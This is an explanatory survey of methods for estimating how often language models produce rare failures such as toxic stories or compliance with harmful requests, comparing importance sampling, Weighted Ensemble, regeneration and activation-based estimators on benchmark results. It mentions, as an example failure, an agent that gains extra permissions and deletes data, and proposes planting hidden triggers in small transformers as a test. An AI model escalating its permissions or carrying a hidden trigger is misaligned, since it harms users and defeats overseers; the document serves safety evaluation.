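Even perfect bins don't remove the randomness of the model's own choices. On the small tree, Liu and colleagues' large-sample formula implies that perfect bins reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of only 1.5. Much of the remaining error comes from the a walkers, because few of them fail and each has a large weight. Putting all the walkers in a single bin would require about 13% more samples than plain sampling.

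### Results on stories and harmful requests

Early in a response, the failure score of the unfinished text is uninformative, because a story that will turn toxic may begin like any other. Liu and colleagues therefore bin early prefixes by clustering the model's activations, and switch to binning by failure score at a later checkpoint.

They first tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. A story counted as a failure if a separate classifier rated it highly toxic. For one prompt, in which a girl finds a strange cabinet, about a million ordinary responses gave a reference failure probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each run of Weighted Ensemble used 14,336 samples.

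| How the method grouped prefixes | Mean estimate | Standard deviation of one run | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| By activations, then by score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |
| By score throughout | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| At random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |

The gain is the number of plain samples that would give the same accuracy, divided by the number used. The top row is the best of the activation-based versions reported for this prompt. Another had a gain of 1.01, no better than plain sampling. The means are less informative than the standard deviations, because the reference comes from only about 13 toxic stories and is uncertain by 28%.

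A gain of about two is modest, but it doesn't reflect how much more likely a developer is to learn that the failure exists. Plain sampling with 14,336 responses would return zero in 84% of runs, whereas the best version of Weighted Ensemble did so in about 3%. A single estimate can still easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

The second test gave harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run.

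| Type of request | Reference | Weighted Ensemble, mean of five runs | Reported spread | Standard deviation of plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 0.52 points | 0.50 points |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 0.76 points | 0.60 points |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.07 points | 0.16 points |

The last column follows from the reference probabilities. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, as in the story test, Weighted Ensemble did better than plain sampling only for illegal goods. Five runs are too few to be sure, but the pattern makes sense because at a probability of 2% or 3%, plain sampling already finds dozens of failures, so the bins can improve little.

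### Learning a score for prefixes

Instead of sorting prefixes into bins, one can train a function to approximate their values. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) calls this a twist function. Its method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, also extends a population of prefixes. After each extension, it weights every prefix by how much the new tokens raised its twist value, then copies prefixes with large weights and drops those with small ones. If the twist function equalled the prefix value and also guided the choice of tokens, every run would return p exactly. Otherwise, the weights correct for the function's errors on average.

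Training raises the function's value on prefixes of responses that have the desired property and lowers it on prefixes that the current sampler produces. For a yes-or-no failure, the responses with the desired property are the failing ones, which are hard to find.

In the toxic-story test, estimates from this method had a standard deviation of 4.31 × 10⁻⁵, a gain of 0.47 by the calculation used in the table, so it needed about twice as many samples as plain sampling. On the request for illegal goods, its estimate was zero in every run. The importance sampler of Angell and colleagues, which uses deliberately unsafe versions of the model as proposals, had a gain of 0.63 on the story. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force for probabilities around 10⁻⁴, so the results depend heavily on the task and the set-up.

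*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tested a version without training. It scored each prefix by generating 20 short continuations and averaging the target token's probability along them. On ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, it was 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling. Repeated copying had filled the population with descendants of a few high-scoring prefixes. Weighted Ensemble partly protects against this because every occupied bin keeps its share of walkers.

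Weighted Ensemble is also more accurate if the definition of failure changes after the run. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold on another story prompt, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. When they reused the old samples, one version of Weighted Ensemble gave 2.85 × 10⁻⁴, twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave 1.13 × 10⁻⁴, and the method of Angell and colleagues gave 1.21 × 10⁻⁴. The last two methods had concentrated on responses that failed under the old definition and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted as failures.

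### Cutting a response and regenerating the rest

Prefixes can also guide a search that always works with complete responses. *Transition path sampling* is a method from chemical physics for studying rare events such as reactions. Jake McAllister Dorman and four colleagues applied it to text in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. Each step cuts the current response at a random place and lets the model write a new ending. If the new response scores higher on the property of interest, the method keeps it. If it scores lower by d, the method keeps it with probability exp(−λd), where λ is the strength of the bias, and otherwise returns to the old response.

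The rule contains no token probabilities because the model generates the new ending, which makes its probabilities cancel out of the Metropolis–Hastings ratio. In the long run, the walk visits each response in proportion to its original probability times exp(λ × score). It also favours high-value prefixes without computing their values, because a prefix whose endings often score well tends to remain after repeated cuts.

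Dorman and colleagues recover the original distribution by combining runs at several bias strengths with some ordinary samples. Each biased distribution has an unknown normalising constant, and they solve for all the constants together so that the reweighted samples are consistent with one another.

They used an eight-million-parameter version of TinyStories and a prompt about a rhinoceros in a forest. They asked how often the model, which was trained on text for small children, writes something very hard to read, as measured by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. They also asked how often it writes extremely likely or unlikely completions. For each question, they compared regeneration with 4.2 million ordinary completions of 100 tokens. Each method generated about 400 million tokens.

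Ordinary sampling found few or no completions in the tails. Regeneration covered the tails and estimated densities orders of magnitude lower, with much narrower relative confidence intervals. It also produced text far outside the training data, including a completion that repeats the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The model gives such text a fairly high probability, although no person would write it.

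No independent figures exist for these tails, so the only checks are internal. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the runs, some of the tail estimates changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude. They also had to cap the readability score, partly because the walk rarely moved away from a few completions that were very hard to read but very likely under the model.

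### Changing the model's weights

Under the ideal sampler, the probability of each next token changes by a factor of v(su)/v(s). A model trained to make these changes would have the prefix values built into its own probabilities, and nobody would have to write them down. *Iterative Unalignment*, the method of Yang and colleagues, trains a modified copy of the language model to serve as the proposal. Each round has four steps:

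1. Draw 128 responses from the current copy.
2. Score them with a *surrogate*, a smooth signal that should rise as failure becomes more likely. If failure means that a certain token appears, the surrogate is the average log-probability of that token over all positions, whether or not it appears.
3. Adjust the copy's weights to raise the surrogate, minus a penalty for moving its next-token probabilities away from the original model's.
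4. Strengthen the penalty if the importance weights have become too uneven, and relax it if they are more even than necessary.

After 300 rounds, the copy stays fixed, and fresh samples from it give an ordinary importance sampling estimate.

The penalty is there because a copy can easily learn to fail in only one way. For example, it might produce the target token immediately, in a context where the original model would almost never use it. The more natural routes to that token would then become rarer in the copy than in the original model, so their importance weights would be very large when they were sampled.

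Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-2. In most of them, failure meant that a given token appeared within 10, 30 or 50 generated tokens, with probabilities down to 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. The structure of these events made accurate reference values possible, because one can take an ordinary response and add up the model's probability of the target token at each position until the token first appears. The average of this sum over many responses estimates the failure probability, even if the token never appears in any of them.

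They measured how many samples each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ and responses of 50 tokens, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples and plain sampling about 92 million. Training offsets much of this saving, but Iterative Unalignment still took only 37 minutes of GPU time in total, compared with 25 days for plain sampling, a speedup of about 950-fold. For responses of 10 and 30 tokens, the speedups were about 1,750-fold and 1,660-fold. The headline claim of a more than 800-fold speedup refers to this group of events and also holds at the stricter accuracy levels they report.

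For more common events, the training takes more computing time than it saves. In one test, the event required three particular words in a fixed order. At a probability of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, the method used more than twice as much computing time as plain sampling, while at 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ it was 35 times as efficient. When the three words could appear in any order, the largest efficiency gain was 11-fold, at a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. The copy then has to cover several ways to reach the same failure, which makes the weights harder to control.

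These events were easy in one respect, since the surrogate was almost ideal. The sums used for the reference values would also have been a better estimator than either method. For the rarest 50-token event, with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, their reported precision implies that about 5,600 ordinary responses would be enough to estimate the probability to within 10%. Yang and colleagues deliberately withheld this information from the methods they compared, because it is seldom available for real failures. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, they suggest rewarding the delete command alone, which is necessary for the failure but does not guarantee it. In a preliminary test, errors grew as the surrogate's target differed more from the actual event.

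### Where regeneration found nothing

Yang and colleagues also compared Iterative Unalignment with regeneration on five GPT-2 events, using ten-token responses. Regeneration used the same surrogate for its score and evaluated 128,000 responses per event. This took an estimated 1.38 times as much compute as Iterative Unalignment, including training.

| Token that counts as failure | Reference | Iterative Unalignment | Regeneration |
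|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| "atten" | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "iminary" | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| "sembly" | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| "soDeliveryDate" | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

They attribute the zeros to the local nature of the search, which struggles to find isolated groups of failing sequences. Two strings that differ in one early token can be far apart for this method, because changing that token means regenerating everything after it. Suppose two clusters of failures share only their first token, and that the value of this one-token prefix is 10⁻⁶. To get from one cluster to the other, the walk has to cut right after the first token and then write a failing ending in one attempt. Only about one such cut in a million succeeds, unless the score rewards some responses in between. (In the pseudocode that Dorman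 and colleagues print, a cut always keeps at least one generated token, so a walk can never change its first token at all.)

The experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation than it appears from the table. A rare token is a poor example of an isolated cluster because it can follow many different prefixes, each time with a small probability. The bias was also mild. Making the target 22,000 times as likely at one position in a ten-token response raises the average log-probability by 1, which multiplies the response's weight by only 2.7 at the strongest bias tested. Regeneration produced "atten" about six times as often as ordinary sampling. At six times its ordinary rate, "iminary" would appear about 1.3 times in 128,000 responses, so finding none is unsurprising. Yang and colleagues used the same bias strengths for every event, and stronger ones might have found more.

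More generally, these methods can miss failures without the usual warning signs. According to Yang and colleagues, walks can pass the standard convergence check, which tests whether separate walks agree with one another, without reaching a failure. This is possible because walks that all miss the same cluster still agree. The other methods can miss failures too. In Weighted Ensemble, a cluster gets no walkers if none of them reaches a prefix that leads to it, and Iterative Unalignment may never find the failures that its surrogate misses.

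### Random inputs

Nearly all of this work concerns the responses to one fixed prompt. In Wu and Hilton's problem, the input is random and the model's answer is deterministic. The prefix methods apply directly if the input distribution D generates its tokens one by one, for example if D is another language model that writes prompts. A walker is then an unfinished prompt, and its value is the probability that the finished prompt causes a failure. D extends the prompts, and the model under test runs only on the complete ones. If the response is random too, the methods can treat the prompt and response as one long sequence.

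Some advantages disappear with the change. One run of a language model gives the probability of every possible next token, which is how Yang and colleagues obtained their reference values. Learning how each possible last token of a prompt affects the answer requires a separate run of the model under test for each one, or about 50,000 runs for a typical vocabulary. Long prompts also make importance weights harder to control, because each weight is the product of one factor per generated token. Suppose the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average squared weight, which would be 1 if all weights were equal, is then 1.6 for 50 tokens and about 22,000 for 1,000 tokens. Weighted Ensemble avoids this problem because it never changes D. But no method can regenerate the rest of a real user's message from the true distribution. It would need a model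 of how users write, and the estimate would then apply to that model rather than to real users.

Wu and Hilton drew the tokens independently, which makes a prefix much less informative. In ordinary text, an early turn towards a dangerous subject makes many later dangerous words more likely. Among independent tokens, an early token can raise the value only through its own effect on the model's final output. Weighted Ensemble could otherwise form its bins from the activations of a model that generates D, but here those activations would carry no information about the tokens still to come. The activations of the model under test might still help, since that model processes the same tokens from left to right. Independent tokens can, however, be sampled in any order, so if one position near the end matters most, the sampler can start there.

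No token order helps when failure depends only on a match between two tokens. In Wu and Hilton's example, every prefix has a value of 2 × 10⁻⁵ until the final token, when the value becomes 0 or 1. Because no prefix is more promising than another, Weighted Ensemble can at best equal plain sampling. For random inputs, Parulekar and Liu instead apply splitting to levels of a score in activation space. Their method starts from the activation after the whole input, so it doesn't matter which token comes last.

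## How the substitutes compare when the true probability is known

Two studies compare methods for random inputs on the same test, where the true probabilities are known. Wu and Hilton built the test, and Parulekar and Liu reused it in July 2026 with a different scoring rule. Searching through tokens beat extrapolating from activations in Wu and Hilton's study but lost to it in Parulekar and Liu's, largely because the two studies treat an estimate of exactly zero differently.

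### The targets and the budget

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. They defined eight input distributions with independent tokens, including random hexadecimal characters, random English words, and Python tokens ending in a colon. For each of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, they ran the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and counted how often each token had the highest logit. They then picked 256 tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

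Each method had a budget equivalent to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs per target. When the true probability is 10⁻⁷, plain sampling with that budget estimates the probability as zero more than 99% of the time.

The "true" probabilities are estimates from 2³² samples. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only 4.3 times on average, so its measured probability has a relative error of about 48%, as Parulekar and Liu calculate. The error falls to 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷. Selecting only tokens that appear at least five times adds a small bias, because a token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ still qualifies about 7% of the time. Some of the rarest targets are therefore less likely than listed, and an accurate method will seem to underestimate them.

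### Itakura–Saito loss and the fitted correction

Ordinary squared error is no use at this scale, because answering zero for every target would look nearly perfect. Wu and Hilton used the *Itakura–Saito loss*, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate p̂:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

If the true probability is 10⁻⁷, an estimate of 10⁻⁸ has a loss of 6.7 and an estimate of 10⁻⁶ has a loss of 1.4. At a factor of 100, the loss is 94 for an underestimate and 3.6 for an overestimate. ARC's summary inverts the ratio, which would give overestimates the larger loss. The loss is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that someone who is unsure of the true probability does best by reporting their average estimate of it.

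The token samplers often return an estimate of zero, which has infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with a·xᶜ + b before scoring, where b turns a zero into a small positive number. They chose a, b and c separately for each method, model and distribution. Each choice minimised the loss on targets with known probabilities, excluding the target being scored.

With this correction, the loss measures how well a method's estimates distinguish likelier targets from less likely ones, but not whether the uncorrected estimates are accurate. If a method's estimates were all exactly 50 times too high, setting a to 1/50 would give it a perfect score. A developer estimating a single unknown probability cannot make this correction.

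It also sets a floor on performance, because a method that always returns zero becomes a constant guess, and the best constant is the average of the true probabilities. If the targets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, that average would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and the loss about 2.4.

### The original ranking

By this measure, both token samplers beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which recombines parts of real activations. QLD beat the one-dimensional normal fit, which was barely better than the best constant. This order held across the three models as a whole, though results varied a lot between distributions. In 2025, Hilton concluded that methods that search through inputs were "in the lead".

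That lead may have been smaller than it looked, because the bug that Parulekar and Liu fixed in QLD's code had made QLD's results worse in the original comparison. On the other hand, the samplers were fairly simple. ARC says that more advanced ones, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have done better, but that it did not try them because it was more interested in activation methods.

The ITGIS sampler, which reweights each position independently, did better on smaller models, while MHIS, which moves between strings by changing one token at a time, did better on larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate with linear functions and more responsive to combinations of tokens. This explanation fits ITGIS's difficulty with matching tokens.

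### What happens when a zero counts as a zero

Parulekar and Liu object that the correction requires the very probabilities that the methods are supposed to estimate. Their *Shifted-Power Bregman loss* scores the raw estimates instead. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

p^(α−2) × the integral of (t − p)/(t + ε)^α from t = p to t = p̂.

The factor in front makes the loss for a given relative error about the same for rare and common targets. The parameter α controls whether overestimates or underestimates produce the larger loss. At α = 1.5, an estimate that is m times too high produces about the same loss as one that is m times too low, and at α = 2 the function is almost the Itakura–Saito loss. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when a probability is zero.

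The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. GA-AMLS is Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies splitting to activations.

| Cost profile and model | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs (α = 1.5), 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| Equal costs, 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| Equal costs, 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| Underestimates cost more (α = 2), 1 layer | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
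| Underestimates cost more, 2 layers | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Underestimates cost more, 4 layers | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Both activation methods now beat both token samplers on every model. GA-AMLS does better than QLD when the loss penalizes underestimates and overestimates equally, though the two nearly tie at two layers. QLD does better when the loss penalizes underestimates more, because it mostly overestimates.

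Hexadecimal strings strongly affect these averages. Without them, the two-layer tie at equal costs becomes a clear win for GA-AMLS, 19 against 52. Hexadecimal strings also account for about 90% of QLD's loss on the two-layer model at α = 2, and 98% on the four-layer model.

The table supports ARC's explanation about interactions between tokens, this time without any fitted correction. With equal compute, ITGIS's loss triples from one layer to four, while MHIS's falls slightly. ITGIS does better on six of the eight distributions at one layer, and MHIS on six at four layers. On the "icl" distribution, ITGIS's loss rises from 38 to 940 while MHIS's falls from 219 to 39. There are only three models, each with its own set of target tokens, so depth may not be the only cause.

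The samplers' losses depend heavily on ε, which has to be chosen. At the value used for the equal-compute comparison, 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the loss for an estimate of zero is 30 when the true probability is 10⁻⁹, about the same as for an estimate that is off by a factor of 290. The loss rises to 334 when the true probability is 10⁻⁷, and to about 3,400 at 10⁻⁵. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the samplers' losses fell steeply as ε grew, and at the largest values their position relative to the activation methods shifted. The equal-compute comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD was stable throughout.

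The methods also used very different amounts of computing. On the two-layer model, one estimate took 408 seconds with GA-AMLS, 132 with MHIS, 72 with ITGIS and 1.3 with QLD. GA-AMLS performed about 40 times as many arithmetic operations as MHIS. An MHIS walk 40 times as long might have returned fewer zeros, so the results do not show that GA-AMLS performs better than MHIS with the same amount of computing.

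GA-AMLS's advantage over QLD also depends on how rare the target is. With equal compute, GA-AMLS had the lower loss on all three models for targets that appeared between 50 and 200 times in the reference samples, where the true probabilities are fairly reliable. For targets that appeared at least 2,000 times, QLD did better on the two larger models, with losses of 15 and 10 compared with 89 and 31 for GA-AMLS.

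### A constant guess as a yardstick

None of the raw averages is good. At equal costs, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of m has a loss of about 2(√m + 1/√m − 2), so a loss of 17 corresponds to being wrong by a factor of about 110 on every target. Always answering 10⁻⁷ would give an error of at most a factor of 100, because all the targets lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The loss would be at most about 16 on any target and about 5 on average, which is lower than any method's average in the table.

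The same is true when underestimates are penalized more than overestimates. Always answering 10⁻⁵ would then give a loss of at most 8.2 and about 4 on average, while QLD's best average loss is 7.9. QLD's tendency to overestimate helps it under this profile, but a constant high guess has the same advantage without any estimation.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the methods because the constant guess uses the known range of the targets, while a developer who faces a real failure doesn't know whether its probability is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻³⁰. The averages also give great weight to the worst errors. But the errors vary a lot between targets. In Parulekar and Liu's repeated runs, the standard deviation of the errors was 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten for GA-AMLS, depending on the model and distribution, and 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. For a constant guess it would be about 1.2.

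After the fitted correction, which gives every method the same information about the range, the token samplers and QLD beat the best constant. Their estimates therefore contain information about which targets are more likely, but the raw estimates are not yet reliable enough to use as probabilities.

### Whether a search can cover the failures

A token search works only if the failing inputs have enough in common for one proposal to cover them. It cannot rely on a few dominant strings the way engineers rely on a few dominant cut sets. Suppose an input has 30 characters, each drawn from 16 equally likely ones. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to about 10²⁷ failing strings. If failure requires particular characters at seven or eight positions, these strings form a subcube, and a proposal that fixes those positions and leaves the rest unchanged covers them all. But the same number of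 strings could be scattered with no common pattern.

As Hilton points out, covering them broadly matters more here than in ordinary adversarial testing, where a single failing input is a success.

ITGIS can represent a subcube exactly, so its better results on the one-layer model suggest that failure sets there are closer to that shape. The estimates of zero don't show whether the failures are scattered or concentrated in a region that the search missed because the target's logit was a poor guide.

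The 2³² reference samples could separate these explanations. For a target with probability 10⁻⁶, they contain about 4,300 failing strings, which are a fair sample of the whole failure set. ITGIS's proposal q assigns each of these strings a probability that anyone can compute. If A is the average of D(x)/q(x) over the failing strings, the number of samples that ITGIS needs for a relative error of 10% is

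100 × (A/p − 1).

With p = 10⁻⁶, about 10,000 samples would be enough if A = 10⁻⁴, but A = 0.1 would require ten million, only ten times fewer than plain sampling. The failing strings have to be drawn from D rather than from the sampler, because a sampler mostly produces failures that it covers well. Grouping the strings by shared tokens would then show whether a better proposal exists. A group with 1% of the failure probability would supply about 43 of the 4,300 strings.

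Even a clear answer for these models might not carry over to ordinary prompts, because the test's tokens are independent. In real text, failures could cluster around a few kinds of document, which would make them easier to cover, or they could take far more forms than a search can cover. Finding out would require repeating the measurement on prompts generated by a language model. Running a large model 2³² times takes a lot of compute, so the check would probably be limited to less rare failures.

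### Whether a method has to find a failing input

Every search returns zero unless it finds at least one failure. For some problems, the probability is known even though nobody can find an example. The standard case is a hash function, such as SHA-256 in ARC's example. In Hilton's version, the goal is to find an input whose hash is a long string of zeros.

Let the input be 512 random bits, and let failure mean that the code begins with 128 zeros. If the function behaves like a random one, the failure probability is 2⁻¹²⁸, or 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹. No published method finds a failing input much faster than trying inputs one after another, which would take about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. The estimate is still accurate, because about 2³⁸⁴ of the possible inputs fail and chance would change that number by only one part in 2¹⁹². It is accurate for this particular failure, not only on average as in the earlier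 case with 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

The example proves that finding a failure is not always necessary. It doesn't show that failures in language models behave like the one in the example, and language models are not designed to hide their failing inputs. The example's relevance to a language model depends on whether the model has internal structure that an estimator can use in the same way.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of such structure. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The catastrophe then has probability 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three probabilities, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Hilton imagines three neurons that each check a different detail of the input, such as the president's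 name. An estimator could detect that something bad happens if all three are active, even if nobody knows an input that activates them together.

The answer depends entirely on the conditions being independent. If each condition made the next one hold 10% of the time, the probability would be 10⁻⁸, ten orders of magnitude higher. In real prompts, such a correlation may come from the world people write about rather than from the model, so studying the model's internals might not reveal it. Wu and Hilton use independent tokens, which removes this source of error and makes their test easier than ordinary use for any method that multiplies probabilities.

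The Alignment Research Center now works from a conjecture it calls the *matching sampling principle*. The conjecture is that, for any type of network, some algorithm can use a short description of the network's structure to deduce an estimate of its average output that is at least as accurate as random sampling in the same time. Matching plain sampling is not enough for rare events, because sampling's typical error is larger than the probability being estimated. The centre expects to do much better than sampling on trained networks because they have so much structure, but this hope is not part of the conjecture.

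So far its successes are with random objects. One algorithm estimates the size of an intersection of randomly chosen half-spaces. Such an intersection resembles the region of activations where a target token scores highest, but a language model's half-spaces are defined by learned vectors, and the centre lists that case as an open problem. It also reports an algorithm that is competitive with sampling on simple networks with random weights. Parulekar and Liu note that later work of this kind can beat sampling on some low-probability events. Hilton said in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated the principle in realistic transformers.

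Wu and Hilton's test cannot settle the question, because every target had appeared in the reference samples. The events are also simpler than the ones that cause concern. ARC points out that a developer could block a single dangerous token with a filter, whereas a harmful plan may take many steps. A broader definition of failure can still be precise, for example "a second model, when asked, reports that this code contains a bug", but QLD and GA-AMLS do not currently apply to such an event. Parulekar and Liu say it is untested whether activations in a model with four layers and 512 dimensions behave like those in a modern one.

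Planting a failure in a model would be a more direct test. Researchers could set the weights of a small transformer by hand so that it outputs a certain token only when a hidden condition holds. They could choose a condition that no search is likely to satisfy but whose probability they can calculate, such as a match with a secret code or, in a harder version, with a hash value. A second transformer would contain the same machinery with a condition that no input can meet, so its true failure probability would be zero. If an estimator came close to the true probability for the first and gave a far lower one for the second, that would show it does not need to find failing inputs, at least for failures of that kind.

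Such a test would also have to specify what information the estimator is given. Hilton concedes that there may be no efficient way to detect a planted trigger, and that the algorithm may need advice that points it out. If an estimator succeeds only with this advice, someone would still have to discover the trigger's structure, which could be as hard as finding an input that sets it off.
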